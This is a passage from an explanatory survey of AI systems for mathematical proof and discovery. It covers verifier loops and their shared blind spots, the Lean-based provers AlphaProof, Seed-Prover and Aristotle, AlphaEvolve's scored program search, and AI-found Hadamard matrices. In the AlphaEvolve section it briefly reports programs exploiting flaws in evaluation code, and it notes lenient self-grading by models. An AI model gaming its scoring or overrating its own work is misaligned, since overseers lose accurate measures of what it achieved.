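If the program demands five acceptances and each check errs independently, a correct proof passes all five with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. A wrong proof passes with probability 0.1⁵, or 0.00001. The chance that an accepted proof is correct becomes

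(0.3 × 0.59) / (0.3 × 0.59 + 0.7 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.99996

so only about one accepted proof in 25,000 is wrong. The price is that the program turns away 41% of correct proofs, but it can revise them or start again.

The checks are not independent, though, because the same model makes all of them. Suppose that one wrong proof in ten contains an error that the model always misses, and that the checker catches all other wrong proofs. A single check still accepts 10% of wrong proofs, as before, but those proofs pass every check, while correct proofs fail some by chance. After five acceptances, a proof is correct with probability 0.177/(0.177 + 0.07), or about 72%, which is lower than after one acceptance.

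| Wrong proofs that always pass | Correct after one acceptance | Correct after five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 99.996% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 96% |
| 1 in 10 | 79% | 72% |

All three rows look the same after a single check, so a developer can't predict from the checker's error rate on one run how much repetition will help. Huang and Yang judged from experience, without measuring the error rate, that their checker seldom missed critical errors and that a few more runs would very likely catch any it did miss. The claim about extra runs is true only of errors that the model can sometimes detect.

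Each round of revision fixes only the faults that the checker noticed, so repeated revision may gradually turn an obviously wrong proof into one that is convincing but still wrong.

DeepSeek's rule that a proof must pass all 64 checks also requires a very reliable checker. If each check independently had a 90% chance of accepting a correct proof, only about one correct proof in 850 would pass. The olympiad proofs did pass, so the checker must have been much more consistent than that, at least on proofs the model had already polished, though all 64 checks could still miss the same mistake.

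### Evidence of shared mistakes

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested this kind of checking on 21 research-level proofs that experts had already judged. When a model read each proof as a whole, it caught eight of the ten wrong ones. The two it missed were on topics it didn't know well and presented false mathematics in a rigorous style. Rereading such proofs, even many times, is unlikely to reveal the errors.

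Sun then made the model expand every step and state where each theorem came from. With this procedure, the model rejected all ten wrong proofs but failed to confirm three correct ones. One of these three relied on a certain kind of group being linear, which specialists take for granted but the model did not assume. The sample is small, and Sun selected difficult cases, so the figures are weak evidence of how often such errors occur.

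Models can also grade proofs too leniently. When the MathArena team compared model judges with human reviewers on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its own proofs 85.7%, while the human reviewers gave them 74.4%. Bias towards its own work does not fully explain this, because it overscored Claude Opus 4.6 by even more, giving it 66.1% where the humans gave 47.0%. GPT-5.4's grades almost exactly matched those of the human reviewers.

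Taking the lowest mark from three different models brought the scores within one percentage point of the human reviewers' scores. The reviewers had read the models' explanations, which may have made the two sets of marks more similar. Still, the result supports Huang and Yang's suggestion that different models should check each other, which would not require tools.

Checking matters more in research, where the statement to be proved may be false. MathArena altered results from recent papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5.5 scored 72% for refusing or spotting the error, but every other model in the paper's main comparison scored below 40%. A checker that accepts any proof of these altered statements is wrong, since no correct proof exists. Olympiad problems don't test for this weakness, because contestants can trust that a statement they are asked to prove is true.

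The system described in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) also solved five of the six olympiad problems, but experts in number theory found that some of its proofs of research conjectures were wrong.

### Is the loop an agent?

Huang and Yang's loop is a form of test-time compute, because the model acts only on its own text. A developer who withheld code, search and proof checkers could still use it. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes the loop as "agentic", and Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, list it among agents for natural-language reasoning. It does resemble an agent, since it plans a proof, criticises it and tries again after failure.

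Much of the persistence also comes from the surrounding program. Huang and Yang's code controls when the model drafts, criticises and stops. DeepSeekMath-V2 is a harder case, because its training rewards the model for finding and fixing faults before it answers. Shao and colleagues describe it as "explicitly aware of its reward function". That makes it more goal-directed than a model that follows a script, though it has no more ways to affect the world.

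It is also becoming harder to tell whether a commercial model contains such a loop of checking and revision. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model released before the 2025 contest scored just under 5% on that year's paper. Better training may explain most of this rise, but companies can also build checking into their products. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes ChatGPT-5.5 Pro, a related product, as several models combined in an "opaque, unified framework".

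Adding tools to a loop of this kind is easy. Ju and colleagues did so in Rethlas, which can also browse the web. So whether a loop has agentic features depends mainly on what its operator connects to it.

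## Formal provers: AlphaProof, Seed-Prover and Aristotle

When a text model checks its own proofs, it can accept the same wrong step every time. A formal prover avoids this by writing its proofs in Lean, whose kernel checks them. Google DeepMind used this approach with AlphaProof to reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 olympiad. In 2025, ByteDance attempted the olympiad with Seed-Prover, and the startup Harmonic attempted it with Aristotle.

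### How AlphaProof searches

A Lean proof starts from a goal, the statement to prove. A short instruction called a tactic replaces the goal with easier ones. The induction tactic, for example, leaves two goals: the starting case and the step from each number to the next. The proof is complete when no goals remain. Proving a theorem this way resembles playing a game with fixed rules, and Google DeepMind already had AlphaZero, an algorithm that had taught itself chess, shogi and Go.

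Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof as a pre-trained language model coupled with AlphaZero. As the blog post *alphaproof and the imo* explains, AlphaZero has a neural network that predicts how well a single move will turn out, and a tree search that uses these predictions to look further ahead. In AlphaZero's usual form, the search repeatedly tries the move with the highest value of

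*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

where *Q* is the average value of the positions the search has reached through this move, *P* is the probability the network gave the move beforehand, *N* is the number of visits to the current position, *n* is the number of times the search has tried this move there, and *c* is a constant.

Suppose *c* is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times, with two tactics available. The first has *Q* = 0.6, *P* = 0.6 and 87 tries, so it scores about 0.67. The second has *Q* = 0.4, *P* = 0.4 and 13 tries, so it scores about 0.69. The search tries the second tactic next, despite its lower *Q* and *P*, because that tactic has been explored less.

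The network needs many problems to train on, but people have written few formal proofs. Google DeepMind therefore trained a version of Gemini to translate ordinary problems into Lean and gave it about a million of them. Chen and Jiang put the resulting set at 80 million problems, so the translator evidently produced many versions of each. Even a bad translation can be a usable exercise, because it is still a definite statement that the prover can try to prove or disprove.

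Every proof that Lean accepted then served to train the network, so AlphaProof needed no trained verifier of the kind that DeepSeek built.

Chen and Jiang report that as training progressed, AlphaProof needed fewer search steps for the same problems. *Reap* (2026) measures this effect in a lightweight prover that also uses tree search. With 32 attempts per problem, the prover solved 152 of 244 formalised contest problems before reinforcement learning and 195 after it. On 151 problems it solved at every stage, the average search tree shrank from 2,368 positions to 119, and the median from 901 to 3. At least on those problems, the network had learned to go almost directly to steps it had previously found by trial and error.

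AlphaProof also kept training during the olympiad. When it couldn't solve a problem, it generated variants, tried to prove them, and trained on the proofs it found until it could solve the original. In a forum post, Rute (2024) relays examples from an interview with Google DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli: the system might try a statement only for even numbers, rational numbers, or numbers below some bound.

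This takes more compute at test time than longer reasoning does, because it changes the model itself. It also requires a reliable way to check proofs, since a model that trained on its own wrong proofs could get steadily worse.

### The silver medal of 2024

AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest problem in the competition, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system, solved the geometry problem. Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave all four solutions full marks, for a total of 28 points, one short of gold.

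Once people had translated the problems, the systems solved one within minutes but took up to three days over the others.

Geometry needed its own system partly because Lean's library had little support for it. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, who developed AlphaGeometry 2, add that most AI systems still had difficulty with geometric objects and their interactions. In AlphaGeometry 2, a language model suggests extra points and lines, and a program called a symbolic engine applies fixed rules of geometry to work out what follows. For the 2024 problem, the system added a point that formed a right angle with two corners of the triangle. This produced several pairs of similar triangles, and the system found the proof in 19 seconds.

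The 2024 system also used code, though the announcement did not mention this. Google DeepMind published the system's method in Nature in November 2025, and a reader quotes the relevant passage in the forum thread *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)* (Wieser, 2025). Four of the six problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. For these, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which could run Python, generated hundreds of candidate answers and found the right one each time.

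Problem 1 shows why code helps. The task was to find every real number α such that ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊*n*α⌋ is a multiple of *n* for every positive integer *n*, where ⌊*x*⌋ means *x* rounded down. A short program would find that α = 1 fails at *n* = 2, because 1 + 2 = 3, and that α = 1.5 fails at *n* = 3, because 1 + 3 + 4 = 8. It would also find that 2, 4 and 6 pass every test, which suggests the correct answer, the even integers. AlphaProof then had to prove that no other number works.

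The system also had a code interpreter, so the silver medal does not isolate the effect of a proof checker. Gemini found the right answer to all four problems that asked for one, but AlphaProof solved only three problems in all, so at least one of those four remained unsolved.

### Building a proof from lemmas

AlphaProof builds its proofs step by step, but ByteDance's *Seed-Prover* (2025) argues that working line by line is often too fine-grained for high-level reasoning. ByteDance's model instead writes a complete Lean proof divided into lemmas, which are smaller statements with their own proofs. Lean shows which lemmas hold and where the others fail, and the model revises its proof. The system saves each proven lemma and can combine it with lemmas from other attempts.

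In its lightest setting, Seed-Prover makes 8 to 16 attempts at a problem and revises each up to 8 to 16 times, which takes an hour or two. The medium setting also applies this procedure to each difficult lemma and can produce proofs of more than 1,000 lines.

In the heaviest setting, the model starts without a plan and proposes about 5,000 conjectures about the problem. For a problem about an unknown function, for example, it might guess that the function is periodic or never takes the same value twice. It tries to prove or disprove each guess, and after several days it has a few thousand proven facts. It then attempts the full proof using a few hundred of the most promising ones. ByteDance found that the lemmas the model rarely managed to prove were often the crucial ones.

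One of ByteDance's results comes close to a same-model comparison. On Problem 2 of the 2022 olympiad, Seed-Prover succeeded in its light setting, which uses about as much computation as writing 64 to 256 complete proofs. Without revision, it needed 8,192 attempts, at least 32 times as many. However, this result comes from a single problem, and the revisions used the model's own summaries of earlier attempts as well as Lean's error messages.

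Harmonic's *Aristotle* (2025) describes a system that combines lemmas with a tree search like AlphaProof's. A language model first writes a proof in ordinary language, breaks it into short lemmas and translates their statements into Lean. Lean returns any errors in the translations, and the model corrects them. The search then tries to prove each lemma, then the theorem. If the search fails, the model keeps the proved lemmas and replaces the others or adds new ones.

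A tactic often leaves several goals, and the tactic is useful only if the search can prove all of them. Aristotle picks the most promising tactic and then works on the hardest goal it leaves. If that goal can't be proved, the search has wasted no time on the easy ones. Aristotle also tries to disprove each goal, so that it can abandon false ones.

Harmonic's training offers some evidence that reasoning in ordinary language helps a formal search. At first, the developers forced the model to write informal comments between the lines of Lean. Later, reinforcement learning alone led the model to write them almost everywhere. Lean ignores comments, so training would probably not have favored them unless they made the model's proofs more likely to succeed.

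Aristotle also trains while it works, using records of its failed attempts. Before the 2025 olympiad, Harmonic found that this training let it solve difficult problems that the original model could not with the same search budget. The paper's description of the method doesn't give the number of problems, and the search budget doesn't include the compute used for the extra training.

Harmonic let its system run code while looking for answers and drafting proofs. But it counted a problem as solved only when Lean accepted a complete proof or, for geometry, when a separate engine verified the solution. ByteDance also describes a geometry engine, but no code execution or library search for the original Seed-Prover. Neither company mentions web search in describing its method.

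### The 2025 exam with and without Lean

ByteDance entered Seed-Prover in the 2025 olympiad by invitation. The system solved Problems 2, 3, 4 and 5 by the 18 July submission deadline and Problem 1 afterwards. Its official result is therefore four problems out of six, worth 28 points, though the Seed-Prover paper's summary gives five problems. *Aristotle* credits Seed-Prover with a gold-medal score, which is correct only if the late proof counts.

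Harmonic reports formal solutions to five of the six problems, has published them, and calls the result "gold-medal-equivalent". In December 2025 ByteDance released a stronger prover, described in *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), and reported how long it took on each problem.

| Problem | Tool-free gold medallists | Seed-Prover | Seed-Prover 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solved | Solved after the deadline | 16.5 hours |
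| 2 (geometry) | Solved | 2 seconds | About 36 seconds |
| 3 | Solved | Solved, heavy setting | 5 hours |
| 4 | Solved | Solved, heavy setting | 8 hours |
| 5 | Solved | Solved, medium setting | 1 hour |
| 6 | Not solved | Not solved | Not solved |

The text models kept to the students' time limit, but Seed-Prover 1.5 took 16.5 hours on Problem 1 alone, with a computing budget equivalent to 20 days on one Nvidia H20 chip. Hours are only a rough measure of computation, though, because the text models may have used far more chips at once.

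Problem 1 is usually one of the two easiest on an olympiad paper, but both of ByteDance's provers took longest on it. This suggests that much of the difficulty lay in writing the argument in Lean. Similarly, in an older set of contest problems, ByteDance found that some of the hardest for Seed-Prover were fairly straightforward in ordinary language but required awkward work in Lean, such as counting the roots of a polynomial.

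Seed-Prover also needed more human help during the exam than the text models, which started from the official wording. Experts translated every problem into a formal statement for Seed-Prover. When a problem required an answer as well as a proof, another ByteDance model suggested candidate answers before the translation.

Anyone can check the published Lean proofs by running them through the kernel and reading only the statements and definitions. Proofs in ordinary language need expert graders, but grading five olympiad problems is fairly little work.

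Using Lean did not produce a solution to Problem 6, the combinatorics problem that the text models had also failed to solve. The original Seed-Prover's result is weak evidence of this, because ByteDance describes searches only on Problems 1, 3, 4 and 5 and the use of the geometry engine on Problem 2. Seed-Prover 1.5, however, did fail on Problem 6. Seed-Prover had already been weaker in combinatorics on problems from past olympiads. It solved 72 of 85 in algebra and 42 of 55 in number theory, but only 7 of 14 in combinatorics.

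Problem 6 was far harder than the other five, which several very different systems could solve. One system could therefore be much stronger than another and still solve the same five problems, so Lean may have made a difference to what the models could solve even though their results matched.

Google DeepMind was in the best position to make a direct comparison, because it had both AlphaProof and Gemini. A reader in the forum thread on AlphaProof asked whether the company had tried AlphaProof on the 2025 problems, but nobody there answered.

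### Does a checker add problems or only certainty?

The 2025 exam fits the view that a proof checker makes solutions more certain but doesn't make more problems solvable. The 2024 exam fits it less well, because Google DeepMind also tried a natural-language system on that year's problems and said only that the results "showed great promise". If that system had matched AlphaProof, the company would probably have said so.

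At the time, formal provers had a big advantage in training because Lean could mark millions of attempts reliably, and nobody had published a comparable way to mark proofs in ordinary language. *Seed-Prover* still argued in July 2025 that language models struggled to prove theorems in ordinary language because they lacked a clear training signal. That same month, two companies announced gold medals with models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language. This suggests that Lean had been useful mainly as a source of reward, and that the companies had by then found another.

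Seed-Prover's saving on the 2022 problem seems to be stronger evidence that checking lets a model solve more problems, since a developer with only enough computation for 256 attempts would have needed Lean's feedback to solve it. However, ByteDance reports that one of the model's main uses of this feedback was fixing errors in Lean syntax, which a model writing proofs in ordinary language can't make. Part of the saving therefore only made up for what the model lost by having to write in Lean, though the model also used the feedback to rethink its whole approach.

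*Seed-Prover 1.5* calls this loss a "heavy performance tax". It gives the example of PutnamBench, a set of formalised problems from past Putnam contests. AlphaProof solved 56% of them, using about 500 days of computing on one Google TPU chip for each problem. DeepSeekMath-V2, working in text, came close to a perfect score on the 2024 Putnam, whose problems were harder than the PutnamBench average.

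The disadvantage of writing proofs in Lean shrank quickly. Seed-Prover 1.5 solved 88% of PutnamBench with about 10 H20-days per problem, and 11 of the 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam within nine hours. Ju and colleagues report that two other provers, AxiomProver and Numina-Lean-Agent, solved all 12. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, working only in text, scored 86% on the same contest. These results show that by the end of 2025 a system could write its proofs in Lean without falling behind on contest problems. They don't establish that Lean raised any system's score, because the models and the amounts of computation differed.

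Certainty itself can also lead to more solved problems. Suppose one draft in 1,000 is correct, and a text checker accepts every correct draft but also 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, the checker would accept about 11, of which only one would be correct. A developer who had to submit one would usually choose a wrong proof. If the model could write the same drafts in Lean, only the correct one would compile.

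Text systems can instead spend computation on this choice. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models that worked without a formal prover, other tools or the internet. It ran a generate–verify loop, then used a separate stage with a large computing budget to choose what to submit. The system scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 olympiad, enough for gold, and its developers released their training data and code. A text-only system could still win gold a year after the first gold medals, although two systems that apparently used tools claimed perfect scores on the same problems.

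It is therefore reasonable to think that a checker adds only certainty on olympiad problems that a strong text model solves fairly often. This is less convincing when a model succeeds once in thousands of attempts, because the developer has to find the successful attempt among the failures.

### Provers that choose their own tools

The 2024 and 2025 systems mostly used the checker in ways their developers had fixed in advance. Liu compares AlphaProof and similar systems to a clever form of brute force, because they search a narrow space and check every candidate automatically. Seed-Prover 1.5, however, chooses its own next step. It can submit a lemma to Lean, search Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, or run numerical experiments in Python, with up to 28 tool calls in any order per attempt. Once Lean accepts a lemma, the system stores it so the model doesn't have to write it again.

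ByteDance trained the model with a reward of 1 for a complete proof that Lean accepted and −1 for anything else. During training, the model's success rate rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while its average number of tool calls fell from about 15 to 10 as it learned to make fewer speculative calls.

It also adjusted how often it searched the library to suit the problem. It searched once or twice per attempt on Putnam problems, but about ten times on FATE-H, a set of graduate-level algebra problems. This makes sense because contest problems need little background, whereas graduate algebra depends on theorems that the model may not recall or be able to cite by their Mathlib names.

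Later versions of the model searched the library less and still solved more problems. ByteDance's explanation is that the model had learned what it found in earlier searches. If so, a developer could train a model with library search and lose less performance by removing the search afterwards. But ByteDance didn't test the model with search switched off, and the searches the model still made may have been the ones it needed most.

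The tool-using prover outperformed the original Seed-Prover's medium setting with much less computation. It solved 359 of 660 PutnamBench problems, compared with 331, and 57 of 100 FATE-H problems, compared with 35. On FATE-X, whose problems are at or above doctoral-exam level, it solved 10 of 100, compared with 9. But ByteDance had also trained the model further and reports no run without Python or without library search, so we can't tell how much of the gains came from the tools and how much from the training.

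Most of the further improvement came from adding reasoning in ordinary language, outside Lean. In the full system, a text model writes a proof, a second model turns it into a Lean outline with unproven lemmas, and the tool-using prover tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If it can do neither, the system breaks the lemma down in the same way. This raised the score on FATE-H from 57% to 80% and on FATE-X from 10% to 33%, though with more computation. When ByteDance trained the model that writes outlines, it also used a text model to reject false lemmas, because this took less computation than disproving them in Lean.

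A developer doesn't necessarily need a specially trained prover. Numina-Lean-Agent, which solved all 12 Putnam problems, is a general coding agent with access to Lean, theorem search and other reasoning tools. Ju and colleagues describe Gauss, an agent from the company Math, Inc., that produced about 200,000 lines of Lean to verify proofs about the densest packing of spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. It started from a detailed human-prepared plan in 8 dimensions and from the original paper in 24. Mathematicians had already solved both problems, so Gauss made their results more certain but didn't prove new theorems.

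Archon, the formal agent that Ju and colleagues built, also starts from an existing proof in ordinary language. It translates the proof into Lean using a search engine for Mathlib, which contains more than 267,000 theorems. In two tests on research-level results, it finished one without help and the other after a one-sentence hint. It also filled gaps in the original arguments, so formalising a proof can require some new mathematics.

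### Whether the statement is the right one

A Lean proof is only as useful as the statement it proves, and some of Lean's conventions make it easy to write the wrong statement. For natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, because subtraction has to return a natural number. The statement that there are two different natural numbers whose difference is 0 is false in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean's kernel would accept a proof of it that uses 2 and 3. Dividing by zero also gives 0 in Lean.

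ByteDance ran into this difficulty when it tried Seed-Prover 1.5 on open questions and conjectures from Paul Erdős's list. It reports proofs for 15 of them, but adds that the problems it solved were mathematically fairly simple or had been mistranslated, so that the prover proved only a trivial or simplified version. It left the mistranslated problems off its own list and concluded that its systems were still some way from helping with important open problems.

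In *Turing Agent*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often such mistakes occur. Their harness uses two kinds of agent. One translates a theorem into Lean, compiles it, and checks its assumptions and conclusion against the original text. The other builds the proof. When it splits a claim into smaller ones, it must first prove in Lean that they together imply the larger claim. Several copies of this agent can then work on the smaller claims at the same time.

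Chen and colleagues tested the translations on 143 problems from theoretical computer science, using two public models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Nearly all the translations passed Lean's checks, but only 57% to 62% were faithful to what the mathematician meant.

They also compared Turing Agent with the same models working directly and inside two general coding harnesses, Codex CLI and Claude Code. Turing Agent produced substantially more faithful translations than the best of these alternatives. Since the underlying models were the same, the improvement came from the harness, but it combines library search, Lean feedback and repeated review, and the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. On another test, which supplied the formal statements, Turing Agent proved about 83% of 248 theorems on the first attempt.

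The harness also finished work that a stronger system had left incomplete. OpenAI's October 2026 collection of AI-written manuscripts included 121 problems in theoretical computer science, and 22 of them lacked a full Lean verification. Turing Agent, running on DeepSeek models, completed three of these, including one that required about a hundred auxiliary claims. It started from the manuscripts' arguments but had to reconstruct missing steps, and it sometimes chose a different construction because Lean could handle it more easily. For instance, where a proof needs the larger of two non-negative numbers *A* and *B*, the agent might use *A* + *B* + 1, which is bigger than both and leaves only simple arithmetic to check.

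## AlphaEvolve: program search with an automatic score

Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. Many mathematical problems instead ask for the best example of something, such as the largest set of grid points in which no three form an isosceles triangle. A program can score each attempt at such a problem. Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve for problems like this. In this system, a language model repeatedly edits computer programs and builds on the edits that score well (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025).

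### How the search works

A person has to supply a description of the problem, a working program to start from, which can be very crude, and an evaluation function that turns the program's result into a number. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025), a later paper that Terence Tao co-wrote, gives the example of joining 50 points with as many lines as possible without creating a triangle or a loop of four lines. The evaluation function could count the lines and subtract a penalty for each forbidden shape.

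AlphaEvolve then repeats the same cycle, often thousands of times:

1. The harness picks a program from its database and puts it in a prompt, along with other earlier programs and their scores.
2. A language model proposes an edit, which can change a few lines or most of the file.
3. The harness applies the edit and runs the new program, usually on easy tests first so that it can drop bad programs early.
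4. The evaluation function scores the result.
5. The new program goes into the database with its score, where it can seed later rounds.

The database keeps a variety of programs as well as the highest-scoring ones, so the search doesn't get stuck on small changes to one idea. In 2025 the edits came from two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the slower but stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro.

AlphaEvolve therefore has two agentic affordances, code execution and an automatic score. The model can't search the web or contact other computers during the cycle, although a user can paste relevant papers into the prompt. The harness, rather than the model, controls when to run a program and when to stop.

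For most problems, Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for a good object rather than build one directly. Each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far. A call to a language model is slow and expensive, but one call can produce a search program that tries millions of objects on its own. Programs that make big improvements tend to do best early in a run, and programs that make fine adjustments tend to do best later.

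They also used a "generalizer mode", in which a program has to solve a problem at every size and its score is an average over many sizes. This is harder, but it can produce a general formula instead of one good example.

### What AlphaEvolve found

Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known construction on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Many of the existing constructions were probably already optimal and so could only be matched. Georgiev and colleagues tested it on 67 problems, some of them already solved. They report that it matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several, and fell short in others.

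| Problem | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplications needed for two 4 × 4 complex matrices | 49 | 48 |
| Points on a 64 × 64 grid with no isosceles triangle | 110 | 112 |
| Points on an 8 × 8 × 8 grid with no five on a sphere or plane | 22 | 23 |
| Volume of a "sofa" that fits round two turns of a corridor in three dimensions | about 1.77 | at least 1.81 |

The matrix result attracted the most attention. The school method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications, because each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 matrices, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

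Finding a method with fewer multiplications is equivalent to writing a particular three-dimensional table of numbers as a sum of fewer simple terms. AlphaEvolve started from a standard program that gradually adjusts the terms until their sum matches the table. Over 15 rounds of edits, the language model changed how this program chose its starting values, added random noise to widen its search, and added a penalty that pushed the numbers towards multiples of one half. The evaluation function rounded the numbers before checking the sum, so any match was exact.

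The new method uses 48 multiplications and works for both real and complex matrices. Novikov and colleagues note that a 47-multiplication method already existed for arithmetic in which the only numbers are 0 and 1, and that other methods with fewer than 49 can't be reused on blocks of a larger matrix. AlphaEvolve's method can be reused this way, so the reduction grows with matrix size. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, using it at all five levels of subdivision takes 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, about 10% fewer.

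Georgiev and colleagues think experts with ordinary software could have matched some of AlphaEvolve's improvements. On one problem, from the design of communication networks, the previous record had taken its discoverer weeks of work. They write that they spent only hours on it, but that a clever human-written program would eventually have found AlphaEvolve's construction too. In cases like this, the system reduced the work needed to get a result that people could have reached without it.

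### Why a construction needs a computer

A mathematician can read a proof and judge whether each step follows, and so can a language model, with some success. But neither can tell just by reading a list of 112 grid points whether any three form an isosceles triangle. Someone has to check the distances in all 227,920 triples. One improvement that Novikov and colleagues report lowered a bound from 0.380926 to 0.380924, which also has to be confirmed by calculation.

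A language model without tools could do some of this arithmetic in its reasoning, but it would be slow and prone to mistakes, and it would have to repeat the work for every candidate. It could also write a good search program for a person to run once. But it would then get no feedback on which ideas had worked, whereas the matrix result came from 15 rounds of edits to programs the system had already scored.

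A numerical score can also show whether a failed attempt was close. Georgiev and colleagues worked on a problem about arranging cylinders so that each one touches all the others. A score based on the distances between the cylinders worked better than a count of how many touched, because it rose as the cylinders moved closer together. The count would have scored a near miss no higher than a hopeless attempt. Lean can show which lemmas in a proof hold, but it can't measure how far a false step is from a true one.

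AlphaEvolve's reliance on an automatic score is also its main limitation. Georgiev and colleagues found that it worked best when the score rose smoothly as candidates approached a good answer, and sometimes struggled otherwise. They also had to design scores that didn't reward trivial solutions, and some programs exploited flaws in the evaluation code. They think the system is good at finding constructions that could already be found with existing mathematics, given enough time and effort, but is probably the wrong tool for a problem that requires a deep new idea.

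### What the model and the user contribute

AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used small language models and gained nothing from larger ones. It needed millions of samples from its model, whereas AlphaEvolve needs thousands. When Novikov and colleagues tested AlphaEvolve with different models, its results kept improving as the models got better.

Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with a cheaper one on an inequality from analysis with a fast evaluation function. The cheaper model cost about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. It needed about twice as many calls to do as well, but it still beat the published bound for much less money, at a few dollars. On a harder problem in finite geometry, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate constructions. A mixture of models sometimes did better than the strong one alone, perhaps because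 the weaker model's suggestions added variety.

Another test varied the number of parallel threads from 2 to 20. With more threads, the system found good constructions sooner but used more model calls in total. All of these tests kept the evaluation function, so they don't measure how much worse the system would do without it.

Advice from the researchers made a big difference. The goal in the finite geometry problem is to find a small set of points with a certain property in a grid of *q*² points. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out a number of points proportional to about *q* log *q*. The researchers then told it that a set could leave out roughly *q*^(3/2) points, which is far better on large grids, but didn't explain how to build one. It soon found sets nearly that good and eventually matched the figure. They also told it that the best set of points on the 64 × 64 grid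 probably had nearly fourfold symmetry and lay mostly near the edges. It found the 112 points after a few days, whereas earlier researchers had tried for months.

Georgiev and colleagues write that setting up a problem usually took no more than a few hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, reports that experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting their goals and scores. Both accounts could be right if a first attempt is quick to set up and most of the work goes into correcting it. Either way, AlphaEvolve is autonomous only in the sense that it runs for days without supervision towards a goal that a person has written as code.

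Other developers can reproduce much of this without Google's models. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents a similar open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. The system also beat two other open systems on six of nine problems with matched settings and budgets, which suggests that the harness's design matters as well as the model.

### Problem 6: finding a tiling and proving it optimal

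Georgiev and colleagues also tried the tiling problem that the gold-medal models had failed to solve at the 2025 olympiad. They asked AlphaEvolve for a program that could tile a grid of any size, and scored it by the number of tiles plus a penalty for breaking the rules. Overlapping tiles made the penalty infinite. A row or column with the wrong number of uncovered squares added a finite amount, so nearly valid arrangements could still guide the search.

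They ran each program on many grid sizes and showed the model what its small tilings looked like, to prompt it to extend the pattern. AlphaEvolve found an optimal tiling for every grid whose side is a perfect square, including 2025, which is 45². Some of its programs produced the right tilings by chance, without using the principle behind them.

Georgiev and colleagues point out that tools such as Deep Think could not find even the construction. This is fair evidence that running code helps to find it, but the systems compared used different models. The researchers also scored the programs only on perfect squares, where the optimal pattern is simpler, which gave the search guidance that the olympiad models did not have.

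AlphaEvolve can't currently prove that no tiling uses fewer tiles, which Georgiev and colleagues call the harder half of the problem. There are far too many arrangements for a program to test one by one.

Other systems can sometimes supply the missing proof. One problem concerns finite grids that contain a line in every direction. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction, Deep Think proved a formula for its size, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

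### The Hadamard matrix of order 668

Some questions can be answered with a single construction. *GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (2026) points out that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim, which makes disproof attractive for AI search. It lists ten notable conjectures that people claimed to have disproved with AI in 2026. General language models, not AlphaEvolve, produced the best-known constructions of that year, so these results can help test whether this kind of mathematics still depends on running code.

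A Hadamard matrix is a square grid of plus and minus signs in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The rows + + + +, + − + −, + + − − and + − − + form one of order 4. Mathematicians conjecture that such a matrix exists for every order divisible by 4. They were already searching for these matrices by computer before language models. IPM's *Hadamard matrix of order 428 found* reports that a cluster of 16 PCs found the matrix after 12 hours. That left 668 as the smallest order without a known example, and it stayed open for about twenty years.

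On 12 August 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, two collaborators and Claude announced Hadamard matrices of order 668 and of the other eleven orders below 2,000 that were still open. Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues (2026), in *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices*, confirmed all twelve by multiplying them out. They note that the announcement did not explain how the matrices were found.

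Egan and colleagues worked out the structure of each matrix. The one of order 668 comes from four sequences of 166 signs, placed in a standard pattern with a border. Each sequence is compared with a copy of itself shifted by some number of places, with signs moved from the end back to the start. The number of positions where the two disagree is subtracted from the number where they agree. The four differences must add up to −4 for every shift.

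There are about 10²⁰⁰ ways to choose the 664 signs, so nobody could try them all. But a program could measure how far a choice is from meeting the condition and look for changes that bring it closer. *New Hadamard matrices* (2026), a blog post, guesses that the team did something like this, using a strong model, a lot of computing power and an agentic harness optimising a score.

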